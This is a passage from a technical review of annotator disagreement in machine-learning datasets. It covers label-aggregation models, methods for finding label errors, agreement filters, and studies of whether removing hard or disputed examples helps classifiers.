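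The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. A share πₖ of the items have true label k. Each annotator a has a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix, in which θₐ(k, l) is the probability that the annotator answers l when the true label is k. Annotators make their errors independently of one another. If annotator a gave item i the label lᵢₐ, the probability that the item's true label is k is

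pᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ × Πₐ θₐ(k, lᵢₐ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all the labels are then scaled to add up to 1. This formula requires the confusion matrices, but estimating those requires the true labels. The algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two. It can start with the majority labels as a first guess at pᵢ(k), and then calculate

πₖ = average of pᵢ(k) over all items

θₐ(k, l) = (sum of pᵢ(k) over items that a labelled l) / (sum of pᵢ(k) over all items that a labelled)

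It puts these estimates back into the first formula, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method can outperform a majority vote when some annotators are careless. Suppose half of all comments are offensive, one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The careful annotator labels a comment "offensive" and the other two label it "not offensive". The formula gives 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076 for "offensive" and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009 for "not offensive". Dividing 0.076 by the sum of the two gives an 89% probability that the comment is offensive, although the majority voted the other way.

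The same calculation goes wrong when a minority has a consistent view. Suppose three annotators label 100 comments, and Carla doesn't consider joking insults between friends offensive:

| Comments | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hostile insults | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| 20 joking insults between friends | Offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
| 40 harmless remarks | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |

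The majority vote labels 60 comments offensive. Ana and Ben agree with the majority on every comment, so their estimated error rates are zero. Carla labelled only 40 of those 60 as offensive, so her estimated probability of missing an offensive comment is one third. For each joking insult, the formula now gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.2 for "offensive" and 0.4 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0 for "not offensive". The probability of "offensive" is 100%, and further rounds change nothing.

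Carla applied her view consistently, but the model's estimates for her are the same as for someone who missed 20 offensive comments through inattention. The model doesn't use the text of the comments, so it can't detect that she disagreed only about jokes. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes every confusion-matrix entry where the answer differs from the true label as the probability of a mistake. If someone who shared Carla's view replaced Ben, the model would label the jokes "not offensive", and Ana would appear to raise false alarms on a third of the harmless comments.

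The basic model also ignores that items with the same true label can differ in difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. Later models add a difficulty score for each item, and one alternative treats annotators' labels on hard items as effectively random. Neither approach allows an item to have two correct answers.

As Plank argued, a single true label suits only some tasks. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) warn against forcing agreement on tasks that draw on people's experiences and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. In one study they describe, researchers classifying television violence focused so closely on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

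### Looking for mistakes in a model's behaviour

Another way to look for mistakes is to train a model on the labels and see which ones it has trouble learning. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced a method that records the probability a model gives to each item's gold label after every pass through the training data, then calculates their mean and standard deviation. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.04, and the method classes the item as hard to learn. If they are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.27, and it classes the item as ambiguous. An item with a consistently high probability is easy to learn.

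"Dataset Cartography" found that hard-to-learn items were often labelling errors, while ambiguous items, on which the model's predictions fluctuated, were useful for training. Annotators may agree completely on an ambiguous item.

*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a method that compares each label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that item. For each category, the method averages the probability the model gives that category across the items labelled with it. If the average for reviews labelled "positive" is 0.9, a review labelled "negative" that gets a probability of 0.95 for "positive" is counted as a likely error. A "negative" review with a probability of 0.6 for "positive" would not be flagged, even though the model gives "positive" the higher probability. The researchers used the method to find label problems in several well-known datasets, including ImageNet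 and MNIST.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, confident learning assumes one true label per item, and a confident model may have learned the majority's view. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, did not match those that humans recognised.

Researchers have proposed many other signals, including a model's loss on items held out for validation. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared eleven measures of difficulty taken from 29 models. They trained the models on SNLI or MNLI and tested how closely each measure's ranking of ChaosNLI items matched a ranking by the entropy of the human votes. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations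 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 on the SNLI items and from −0.02 to 0.20 on the MNLI items. The cartography measure, which is the average probability a model gives the gold label during training, was among the best on SNLI, but its correlations on MNLI were only 0.11 to 0.18.

The measures also conflicted. Some use only the model's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the labels, while others compare its predictions with the gold label. When a model confidently predicts the wrong label, the first type rates the item as easy and the second rates it as hard. On items that most of the models got wrong, the two types tended to give opposite rankings.

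These results probably understate the relationship somewhat. The ChaosNLI items came from three-to-two splits, so the sample contains few items on which everyone agrees, and a narrow range of disagreement usually lowers a correlation. The models were also small, and the researchers did not tune them individually. But the correlations were no higher than 0.23 on a sentiment dataset that was not selected for disagreement, although its five labels per item give only a rough measure of disagreement.

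VariErr provides a more direct test because its annotators identified their own errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table below gives each method's average precision, which would be 100% if all 129 errors came first.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
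| Dataset cartography (mean probability) | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, given the annotators' reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes from the 100 ChaosNLI annotators | 32.5% | 35 |
| Votes from the four VariErr annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Colleagues' judgments of the reasons | 46.5% | 47 |

GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the annotators' colleagues did. It had the annotators' written reasons, which most datasets lack, while the cartography method had only the labels. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so a current model might do better. The definition of an error also favours the four annotators' votes, because a label that all four chose counts as an error only if all four reject their own reasons.

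When the researchers ranked labels by the four annotators' votes and broke ties with the cartography score, average precision rose to 50.4%, higher than with any single method.

The false alarms are the larger problem for anyone who wants to delete suspicious labels automatically. Deleting all of GPT-4's top 100 would have removed 46 errors and 54 valid labels. At least 43 of those valid labels came from items with more than one defensible answer.

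## How majority votes and agreement filters change a dataset

Few projects try to separate mistakes from legitimate differences label by label. Most apply one rule to every item, and the rule treats both kinds of disagreement alike. The common rules differ in what they discard:

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several labels for an item | The most common label | The minority's labels |
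| Averaging | Several ratings | Their mean, often rounded | The individual ratings and their spread |
| Expert adjudication | A disputed item and its labels | The expert's label | Every label that differs from the expert's |
| Agreement filter | All items with their labels | Items with enough agreement | Disputed items, with all their labels |
| Removing frequent dissenters | All annotators' labels | The labels of those who usually agree with others | Annotators, with everything they labelled |
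| Rewriting guidelines | Disputed items and the old rules | New labels under narrower rules | The earlier labels, and sometimes a distinction between categories |

### Rules that keep the item

A majority vote keeps the item and drops the minority's labels. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from SNLI, its dataset of sentence pairs based on photo captions. The first sentence describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the second describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding one. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so the gold label is neutral.

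When opinion on a comment is closely divided, its gold label also depends on which annotators happened to label it, so a dataset with many such comments will contain similar comments with opposite gold labels.

Averaging ratings hides disagreement in the same way. If five annotators rate a response 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the dataset records 2.6, a middling score that nobody gave. Five annotators who all found the response mediocre could produce nearly the same number.

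An expert adjudicator replaces the annotators' labels on a disputed item with a single judgment. This makes sense when the expert knows something the annotators don't, such as how to read an X-ray. With hate speech, it is less clear who the expert is. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, point out that the adjudicator is often one of the study's authors. They also cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech, so the choice of adjudicator could determine many of the labels.

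Researchers can also rewrite the guidelines until annotators agree. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they don't. To avoid this problem in SNLI, they had crowdworkers write the second sentence as another caption for the same photo. This makes the labels more consistent, and a model trained on them learns to treat two sentences as descriptions of one scene.

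Klie and colleagues describe a blunter remedy, which is to merge categories that annotators confuse. If annotators can't agree on whether comments are "insulting" or "hateful", merging both into "abusive" removes the disagreement but also loses the distinction. Readers often can't check what a project decided, because papers shared their guidelines for only 34% of the annotation tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined.

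### Removing annotators who often dissent

Removing an annotator discards all of that person's labels, including the ones nobody disputed. It can also make disputed items look clear. In the earlier example, Carla labelled 20 joking insults "not offensive" while Ana and Ben labelled them "offensive". Without Carla's labels, Ana and Ben agree on all 100 comments.

Projects usually remove annotators to get rid of spammers, who answer without reading. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets whose spammers had already been identified by other means, such as attention checks, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 survey questions.

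The researchers scored annotators in three ways and removed the lowest scorers first. One score was an annotator's average kappa with everyone else. Another, CrowdTruth, also rises with agreement but falls less for dissent on ambiguous items. The third came from MACE, a model related to Dawid-Skene that estimates how often each annotator is spamming. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE identified spammers best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey, no method ever did better than removing nobody. Once a method had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the labels on each item generally became less varied.

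These methods work well against people who click at random, as simulations confirmed. But most of the real spammers labeled much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with other people fairly often, and so may look less like a spammer than a careful annotator with an unusual view. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and some of the people marked as spammers may have been genuine. Still, the results support the researchers' advice to use other evidence as well, such as the time an annotator spends on each item and test questions with known answers.

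### How an agreement filter changes the mix of items

An agreement filter removes whole items, and it removes some kinds much more often than others. An item's chance of being in the final data is its original frequency times its chance of passing the filter. For a kind of item k, the share of the final data is

final share of k = fₖsₖ / Σ fⱼsⱼ

fₖ is the kind's share of the original items, and sₖ is the probability that an item of that kind passes. The denominator sums over every kind of item, so the final shares add up to 1.

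Suppose a project has 10,000 comments and two possible labels. Easy comments make up 80% of the total, and each annotator gives them the usual label with probability 0.95. The other 20% are hard to label, and the probability is only 0.6. Five annotators label each comment independently. They all agree on an easy comment with probability 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵ = 0.774, and on a hard one with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.088. If the project keeps only unanimous comments, the hard share becomes

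(0.2 × 0.088) / (0.2 × 0.088 + 0.8 × 0.774) ≈ 2.8%

If it requires only four matching votes out of five, easy comments pass with probability 0.977 and hard ones with probability 0.424.

| Rule | Easy comments kept | Hard comments kept | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| At least four of five agree | 7,820 | 848 | 9.8% |
| All five agree | 6,190 | 176 | 2.8% |

The unanimity rule also removes about 1,810 easy comments, almost as many as the 1,824 hard ones, because a single mistake by one of the five annotators excludes a comment. About 12% of the 176 hard comments that survive carry the less common label, because all five of their annotators happened to hold the minority view. Nothing in the final dataset marks any of the 176 as hard, since each has five matching votes, just as the easy comments do.

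The number of annotators matters as much as the rule. When a unanimity rule is applied to the same comments, hard comments make up 12.6% of those kept if two people label each comment and 7.5% if three do. Paying for more labels per comment under this rule therefore leaves fewer hard comments in the dataset.

A filter can also change how often each label appears. For *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), two experts answered questions about how much responsibility or blame a person deserved, and the researchers dropped the 1,161 of 8,800 questions on which the experts differed. The broad mix of questions stayed similar, but the frequencies of the experts' judgments changed, which a check of the question types alone would have missed.

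A higher agreement coefficient after filtering doesn't mean that the annotators were reliable. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), nine assessors judged 253 subject lines generated for a mental-health application, and Krippendorff's alpha was below the usual minimum of 0.667. The researchers raised the required level of agreement until alpha reached 0.70, which left 137 subject lines on which at least six of the nine assessors agreed. The new alpha describes only those 137 lines, which the researchers had selected for agreement. If five annotators labelled 10,000 comments by tossing coins, they would be unanimous on about 625 of them. A unanimity filter would keep those 625, and agreement on them would be perfect even though the labels were random.

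Even researchers who study annotation filter their data this way. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose 61 papers for the gold standard on which they tested their language models, then dropped 20. They dropped some because a third annotator had not settled how many annotation tasks the paper contained, and others because at least two annotators thought the paper contained more than three difficult tasks. The best model then extracted details from 1,603 other papers, but the test could not show how well it handles papers like the 20 they dropped.

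### What SNLI, MultiNLI and HelpSteer2 leave out

For about 10% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, Bowman and colleagues collected four labels in addition to the one from the crowdworker who wrote the second sentence. A pair received a gold label if at least three of the five labels matched. Of the 56,951 pairs they checked, 2.0%, or about 1,140, had no such majority. The released files include these pairs with a dash in place of a gold label, but the researchers left them out of training and evaluation.

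This rule excludes very little disagreement. With five votes and three possible labels, a pair lacks a majority only if the votes split two, two and one. A pair with a three-to-two split, like the one about the person under the parachute, gets an ordinary gold label. About 58% of the checked pairs were unanimous, and roughly 40% received a gold label despite at least one dissenting vote.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same majority rule for MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers ten kinds of writing and speech. They collected extra labels only for the 40,000 development and test pairs. About 720 of these (1.8%) had no majority label, and the researchers advise against using them in standard evaluations. The 392,702 training pairs have only one label each, so they can't show disagreement. In the pairs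 with five labels, the gold label differed from the writer's label 5.6% of the time. If the training pairs are similar, a majority vote would have changed the labels of about 22,000 of them.

*HelpSteer2* excluded more, dropping a pair if even the three closest helpfulness ratings of a response differed by more than two points. The public release had 10,681 pairs, while *Diverging Preferences* puts the full set at about 12,000, so the filter removed roughly 1,300. *HelpSteer2* presents the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise, and acknowledges that annotators may also differ because of subjectivity or individual preference. The individual ratings, including those for the excluded pairs, later became public through *Diverging Preferences*.

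For a second release, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts and responses but asked annotators to compare the two responses directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three closest scores for each pair and excluded the pair if those scores spanned more than two points. For example, they would exclude a pair with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the three closest, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed 10% of the pairs. They then averaged the three scores, rounded the result, and left pairs that rounded to zero out of training. This removed another 22% and left 7,118 pairs.

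Together, the two rules remove every pair on which the retained annotators favoured different responses. Since the scale has no zero, the only opposite scores within two points of each other are −1 and 1. Any mixture of those averages to about zero after rounding, so the second rule removes the pair. A pair can also stay in the data after losing a dissenting score. If the scores are −3, 1, 2 and 2, the −3 drops out as an outlier, which leaves a clear preference for the second response.

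Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843 after the first rule and 0.878 after the second. The researchers took the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but the rules had selected for agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* follows the same procedure for more than 40,000 pairs, but keeps the zero-preference pairs in the public data and excludes them only when training reward models.

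### Whose judgments the majority label represents

Prabhakaran and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each annotator's labels matched the majority labels in three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For joy, most annotators matched the majority about equally well. For disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For sentiment, kappa was very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators. Careless work could explain some of these low scores, and kappa also tends to be low when a label is rare, as disgust may well be.

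In the sentiment dataset, average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences between moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, about 0.26. The reported test also implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so its p-value warrants some caution.

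*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Prabhakaran and colleagues' results support only a modest version of this claim, with a small racial gap and no significant gender gap in one sentiment dataset. The majority among annotators also depends on whom a project hires, so the pattern may differ between projects.

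The effect can be large when a group is small and disagrees often. *NUTMEG* (2025) simulated a majority and a minority with different true labels on some items, and gave the minority a quarter as much data. Standard aggregation methods recovered the majority's labels accurately, but became steadily less accurate for the minority's labels as the two groups disagreed on more items. This result is almost built into the simulation, since a single label can't match two groups that disagree. Someone who checked the output only against the majority's labels would miss the drop in accuracy for the minority.

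### Why projects still use one label

When an item has one right answer, majority voting works because annotators rarely make mistakes on the same items. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for keeping disagreement, citing, among other examples, a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. No expert matched the majority on more than 89% of the images, so they conclude that the majority labels represented the experts poorly. But if the diagnosis was a yes-or-no question and each expert independently misread 15% of the images, agreement with the majority would be about the same, and the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time.

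*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes an alternative to majority voting for subjective tasks, but accepts that majority labels are adequate for part-of-speech tagging, where even one annotator may be enough. Voting also limits the damage a spammer can do. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* concedes that methods that keep every opinion will see limited use until researchers find other ways to maintain quality.

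Products also need consistent policies. A moderation tool has to leave a comment up or take it down, and its users reasonably expect it to treat similar comments alike. But developers can make that decision without first reducing the votes to one label. A forum for teenagers might remove anything that 30% of annotators find offensive, while a forum for political debate might require 80%. *Diverging Preferences* mentions developers who want a model to refuse a request if any user thinks it should. Developers can't apply any of these policies using majority labels alone, because those labels record both a comment that offended 30% of annotators and one that offended nobody as "not offensive".

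## When removing hard examples helps a classifier and when it hurts

Filtering examples by annotator agreement discards information, but it can still produce a better model. The strongest argument for filtering is that hard-to-label items in the training data can cause a model to misclassify clear ones. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) states this argument mathematically.

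### How hard items can spoil easy ones

In this model, everyone gives an easy item the same label. On a hard item, each annotator picks one of two labels at random, and different annotators may favour different labels. If each annotator is equally likely to pick either label, two annotators will agree on half of the hard items by chance, so their disagreements reveal only the other half.

The hard case bias, τ, is the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data. Mistakes on hard test items don't count, since a coin toss decided their gold labels.

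Beigman and Beigman Klebanov began with a learner that minimises 0-1 loss. It draws the straight boundary that misclassifies the fewest training items, counting every mistake equally however far the item is from the boundary.

Suppose that 10,000 comments include 1,500 hard ones, all in a narrow band just on the offensive side of the correct boundary. A few easy offensive comments lie in the gap between the boundary and the band. The coin tosses will give the hard comments about 750 labels of each kind, but chance could plausibly produce 77 more "not offensive" labels than "offensive" ones, an imbalance of two standard deviations. Moving the boundary to the far side of the band would then reduce mistakes on the hard comments by 77 but misclassify every easy comment in the gap. If the gap contains fewer than 77 comments, the learner will move the boundary and misclassify any new easy comments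 that fall in the gap.

The worst case is therefore about 77 of the 8,500 easy comments, or 0.9%. With N training items, of which a share γ are hard, it is roughly

τ ≈ 2√(γN) / ((1 − γ)N) = 2√γ / ((1 − γ)√N)

The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N because chance imbalances grow more slowly than the dataset. With a million comments and the same share of hard ones, the worst case is about 0.09%.

Minimising 0-1 loss takes too much computation on large datasets, so developers use other methods, such as the voted perceptron, which was common in computational linguistics at the time. It goes through the training items one at a time and shifts its boundary whenever it gets one wrong, with larger shifts for items far from the boundary. To label a new item, it takes a vote among all the boundaries it had during training.

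More data may not help this algorithm. In the worst case, all the hard items lie far from the boundary on one side, say the offensive side. Half of them are labeled "not offensive", and each of these moves the boundary deep into the region of easy offensive comments. Misclassified easy comments then move it back, until the next hard item labeled "not offensive" shifts it again.

Suppose again that 15% of items are hard, so 7.5% are hard items labelled "not offensive", and that a strip of easy offensive comments next to the correct boundary holds 5% of all items. In the researchers' simplified model, any of those hard items will push the boundary past the strip, and only a comment from the strip can bring it back. The boundary is therefore past the strip 60% of the time (7.5 / 12.5), so the vote misclassifies the whole strip, which is about 6% of the easy items. This calculation doesn't depend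 on the size of the dataset, so τ stays constant as the dataset grows. The proof covers only the simplified model, in which the boundary can slide but not tilt, though the researchers argue that the model approximates the real algorithm well.

Random labeling errors do much less harm than conflicting labels on hard items. In the example with 10,000 comments, the hard items contributed about 750 labels that conflict with the correct boundary. If 750 errors were instead spread evenly across the whole dataset, only about 118 of the 1,577 comments in the gap and the band would have wrong labels. Moving the boundary past those 1,577 comments would remove 118 training mistakes and create 1,459. Hard items are more dangerous because they can cluster. Joking insults between friends, for example, might cluster because they use similar words. Labels within such a cluster are nearly balanced, so a small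 imbalance can move the boundary.

These theorems show what can happen but don't establish what usually happens. They assume that the hard items lie in one particular place and that their labels carry no information. Many real disputed items have a majority label that reflects something about the item, and they need not all lie where they would do the most harm.

### A test with twenty annotators

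*Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) looked for hard case bias in real data. Students read ten texts and labeled the first appearance of each word "old" if it was related in meaning to an earlier word and "new" otherwise. The study used the labels of 20 annotators, who often disagreed (kappa = 0.45).

A word was easy if at least 17 annotators labelled it "old" or at least 18 labelled it "new", very hard if nine to eleven labelled it "old", and hard otherwise. About 54% of the words were easy, 38% hard and 8% very hard.

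The researchers trained a linear support vector machine, which also draws a straight boundary, and repeated the experiment on 25 random splits of the data. The model used only two features, both measuring how closely a word was related to earlier words. One was based on patterns of word use in newspaper articles and the other on WordNet, a database of word meanings. The researchers assigned the training labels for very hard words by a fair coin flip.

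| Training words | Accuracy on easy test words | Accuracy on hard test words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Easy and a sample of 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding the hard words to the easy ones lowered accuracy on easy test words by 1.7 percentage points and raised it on hard test words by 1.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the 25 splits reused the same words, which tends to make such a test overstate significance. Adding the very hard words as well made no significant difference, and neither did adding only 100 hard words to the easy ones.

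Removing hard words therefore helps or hurts depending on what the model will have to classify. On these figures, training only on easy words gives better overall accuracy if more than about 39% of the test words are easy and the rest are hard.

Hard case bias appeared even though the hard words did not match the worst case in the theory. They lay both near the boundary and far from it, and their labels were less random than coin tosses, with average majorities of 66% for "old" and 71% for "new".

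The researchers traced some of this effect to rare word meanings. In a text that mentioned an observation deck, WordNet linked "deck" to "buy", because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and buying someone can mean bribing them. Most annotators saw no connection. After training on examples like this, the model relied less on WordNet and so missed easy cases such as the link between "stall" and "market". It found 42% of the easy "old" words, compared with 53% after training on easy words alone, though its "old" labels were right more often (92% compared with 84%).

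The two features did not indicate which meaning fitted the text. The surrounding sentence often does, so a model that uses it might learn from "deck" without losing accuracy on "stall". The model's simplicity probably caused some of the harm in this experiment.

### Removing a little or a lot

Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, compared filtering with soft labels on five tasks: rating political bias in blog sentences, checking word stems, recognising entailment, tagging parts of speech in tweets, and rating the sadness of headlines. Most of the tasks had five or ten labels per item. For soft labels, they copied each item once for every label it had received and weighted each copy by its label's share of the votes.

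Soft labels beat ordinary single labels on only one of the five full test sets, and only just. (Results with soft labels have sometimes been better since. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), for instance, they helped a model find more of the most disputed category.)

A moderate agreement filter did better, producing significant overall gains on entailment, parts of speech and sadness. On low-agreement test items alone, the gains were significant for political bias, parts of speech and sadness. For example, the correlation between the model's bias ratings and the annotators' average ratings on these items rose from 0.144 to 0.210.

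The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of filtering because, where several cutoffs were possible, the researchers chose the one that worked best on low-agreement items in separate development data. The sadness result for low-agreement items is also based on only 20 headlines.

In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) asked seven pathologists to classify 3,152 images of colon growths as benign or precancerous. The pathologists split four to three on about 17% of the images. The researchers trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-18, on different parts of the data, ten times each. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random precancerous image a higher score than a random benign one.

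Training on all the images gave an AUC of 84.5%, and leaving out the images with votes split four to three gave 85.1%. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so this gain could easily be chance. Training only on unanimous images gave 79.9%, which is clearly worse. Training only on images with exactly one dissenter gave 83.1%, so mild disagreement didn't make an image useless. However, the researchers did not make these training sets the same size.

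*Agreeing to Disagree* did control for training set size. It used 900 tweets, half of them offensive, at each of three levels of agreement among five annotators. The tweets were about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The researchers trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on each group and on combinations of them. They measured its performance by F1, a score out of 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

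BERT trained on 900 tweets scored 0.746 when annotators agreed unanimously on the labels, 0.734 when they split four to one, and 0.639 when they split three to two. Training on the unanimous and four-to-one tweets together, 1,800 in all, gave 0.755. Adding the 900 three-to-two tweets lowered the score slightly, to 0.745, and giving those 900 random labels lowered it further, to 0.719.

The three studies give a fairly consistent picture when their results are side by side:

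| Task and measure | All items | Without the most disputed | Only the clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias (correlation) | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Entailment (F1) | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech (F1) | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Sadness (correlation) | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 |
| Colon images (AUC) | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.799 |
| Offensive tweets (F1) | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.746 |

Removing only the most disputed items gave the best score on five of the six tasks, though most of the gains were small. Keeping only the clearest items scored lower than this on all six tasks, and lower than removing nothing on five. On Jamison and Gurevych's remaining task, word stems, a moderate filter made almost no difference, and a stricter one was not possible with the labels available.

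### Why the results differ

Strict filters leave less data to learn from. In the entailment task, the moderate filter removed about 29% of the sentence pairs and the strict one about 74%. The strict filter also removed about half of a set of only 100 headlines. Any benefit from more reliable labels seldom outweighed the loss of examples.

The 2014 and 2015 results seem to conflict on which test items benefit from removing hard examples. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), removal helped on easy words and hurt on hard ones, while in Jamison and Gurevych (2015) it often helped most on low-agreement items. But Beigman Klebanov and Beigman removed 46% of the words, including many with a solid majority. Removing only the very hard words, the nearest equivalent to a moderate filter, raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.4% on easy words and from 65.0% to 65.4% on hard ones. Neither change was significant,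 but both are in the same direction as the 2015 results.

Whether removing hard examples helps probably also depends on the number of annotators. Nie and colleagues found that more votes often overturn a three-to-two majority. A filter on five labels per item therefore removes many unreliable gold labels. With 20 annotators, a 14-to-6 majority is much less likely to be due to chance, and removing the item loses more useful information. If the budget allows, collecting more labels for three-to-two items may be better than deleting them.

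Pretraining can improve a classifier far more than filtering does. In Wei and colleagues' filtering experiment, the network started from random weights, and filtering raised AUC by 0.6 points. When the researchers instead started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept all the training images, AUC rose from 84.5% to 92.7%. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, BERT also did better when it first trained on a large older dataset of abusive tweets. It then scored 0.756 without the tweets on which annotators split three to two and 0.752 with them, less than half the gap found without the earlier training.

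### Filtering with pretrained language models

These experiments used BERT, which dates from 2018, and other models that are simpler or had no pretraining. More recent experiments use pretrained language models, but they mostly remove items that a model flags as suspicious rather than items on which people disagree.

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, fine-tuned RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, on three datasets after removing likely label errors. They found the errors with confident learning and dataset cartography, the two methods described earlier. As a control, they also removed the same number of items at random, which separates the effect of choosing particular items from the effect of having fewer. The results for confident learning were:

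| Dataset | Training items | Share removed | F1 with all items | F1 after filtering | F1 after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,337 | 35% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |
| Acceptable sentences | 8,524 | 18% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Emotions | 49,123 | 4% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |

Filtering raised the score only on the smallest dataset, where confident learning flagged more than a third of the items. That gain is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run and amounts to roughly four more correct answers on a test set of about 290 sentence pairs. The much larger drop after random removal also comes from one run.

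On the dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the filter chose items to remove better than chance but still lowered the score. About 82% of the items it removed were labelled "unacceptable", which was already the less common label, so the model may have been left with too few examples of the sentences it needed to recognise. Dataset cartography also lowered the score, and 94% of the items it removed had that label. On the largest dataset, removing items chosen by confident learning was no better than removing items at random.

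A language model's judgment of difficulty can be just as unreliable a guide. *Large-Language-Models-as-a-Judge in Theory-Agnostic Adaptive Metric-Alignment for Prototypical Networks in Personality Recognition* (2026) used language models to flag training texts from which it seemed impossible to infer the writer's personality. Ignoring these texts often improved results on one dataset but did relatively poorly on another, where the researchers concluded that the filter had removed some important examples.

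Developers can also remove bad labels without removing the items. *NUTMEG* uses information about annotators' backgrounds to discard careless labels while keeping those that reflect consistent differences between groups. Models trained on the resulting data significantly outperformed those trained on traditionally aggregated data.

### Hard items with a known answer

Some recent work recommends training mainly on hard examples instead of filtering them out. This work usually concerns examples that are hard for a model to learn but have a known answer.

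*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) tests how the share of hard examples in training data affects a seven-billion-parameter translation model. The researchers had an earlier version of the model translate terms and sentences without any help on terminology. They called an example easy if the translation already contained every required term, and hard if at least one was missing. 47.5% of the examples were easy. They varied the share of hard examples in the terminology data from 0% to 100% and kept the rest of the training the same. Models trained on a larger share of hard examples used the correct terms more often.

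The examples were useful because the model was wrong and the reference translation showed it the right term. A comment that people are evenly split on may be just as hard for a model, but its gold label doesn't correct a mistake in the same way.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, offer a theory of when to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones. They study a classifier with a straight boundary. A separate selector judges whether each item is far from the boundary (easy) or close to it (hard). Both the selector and whoever supplies the training labels may make mistakes.

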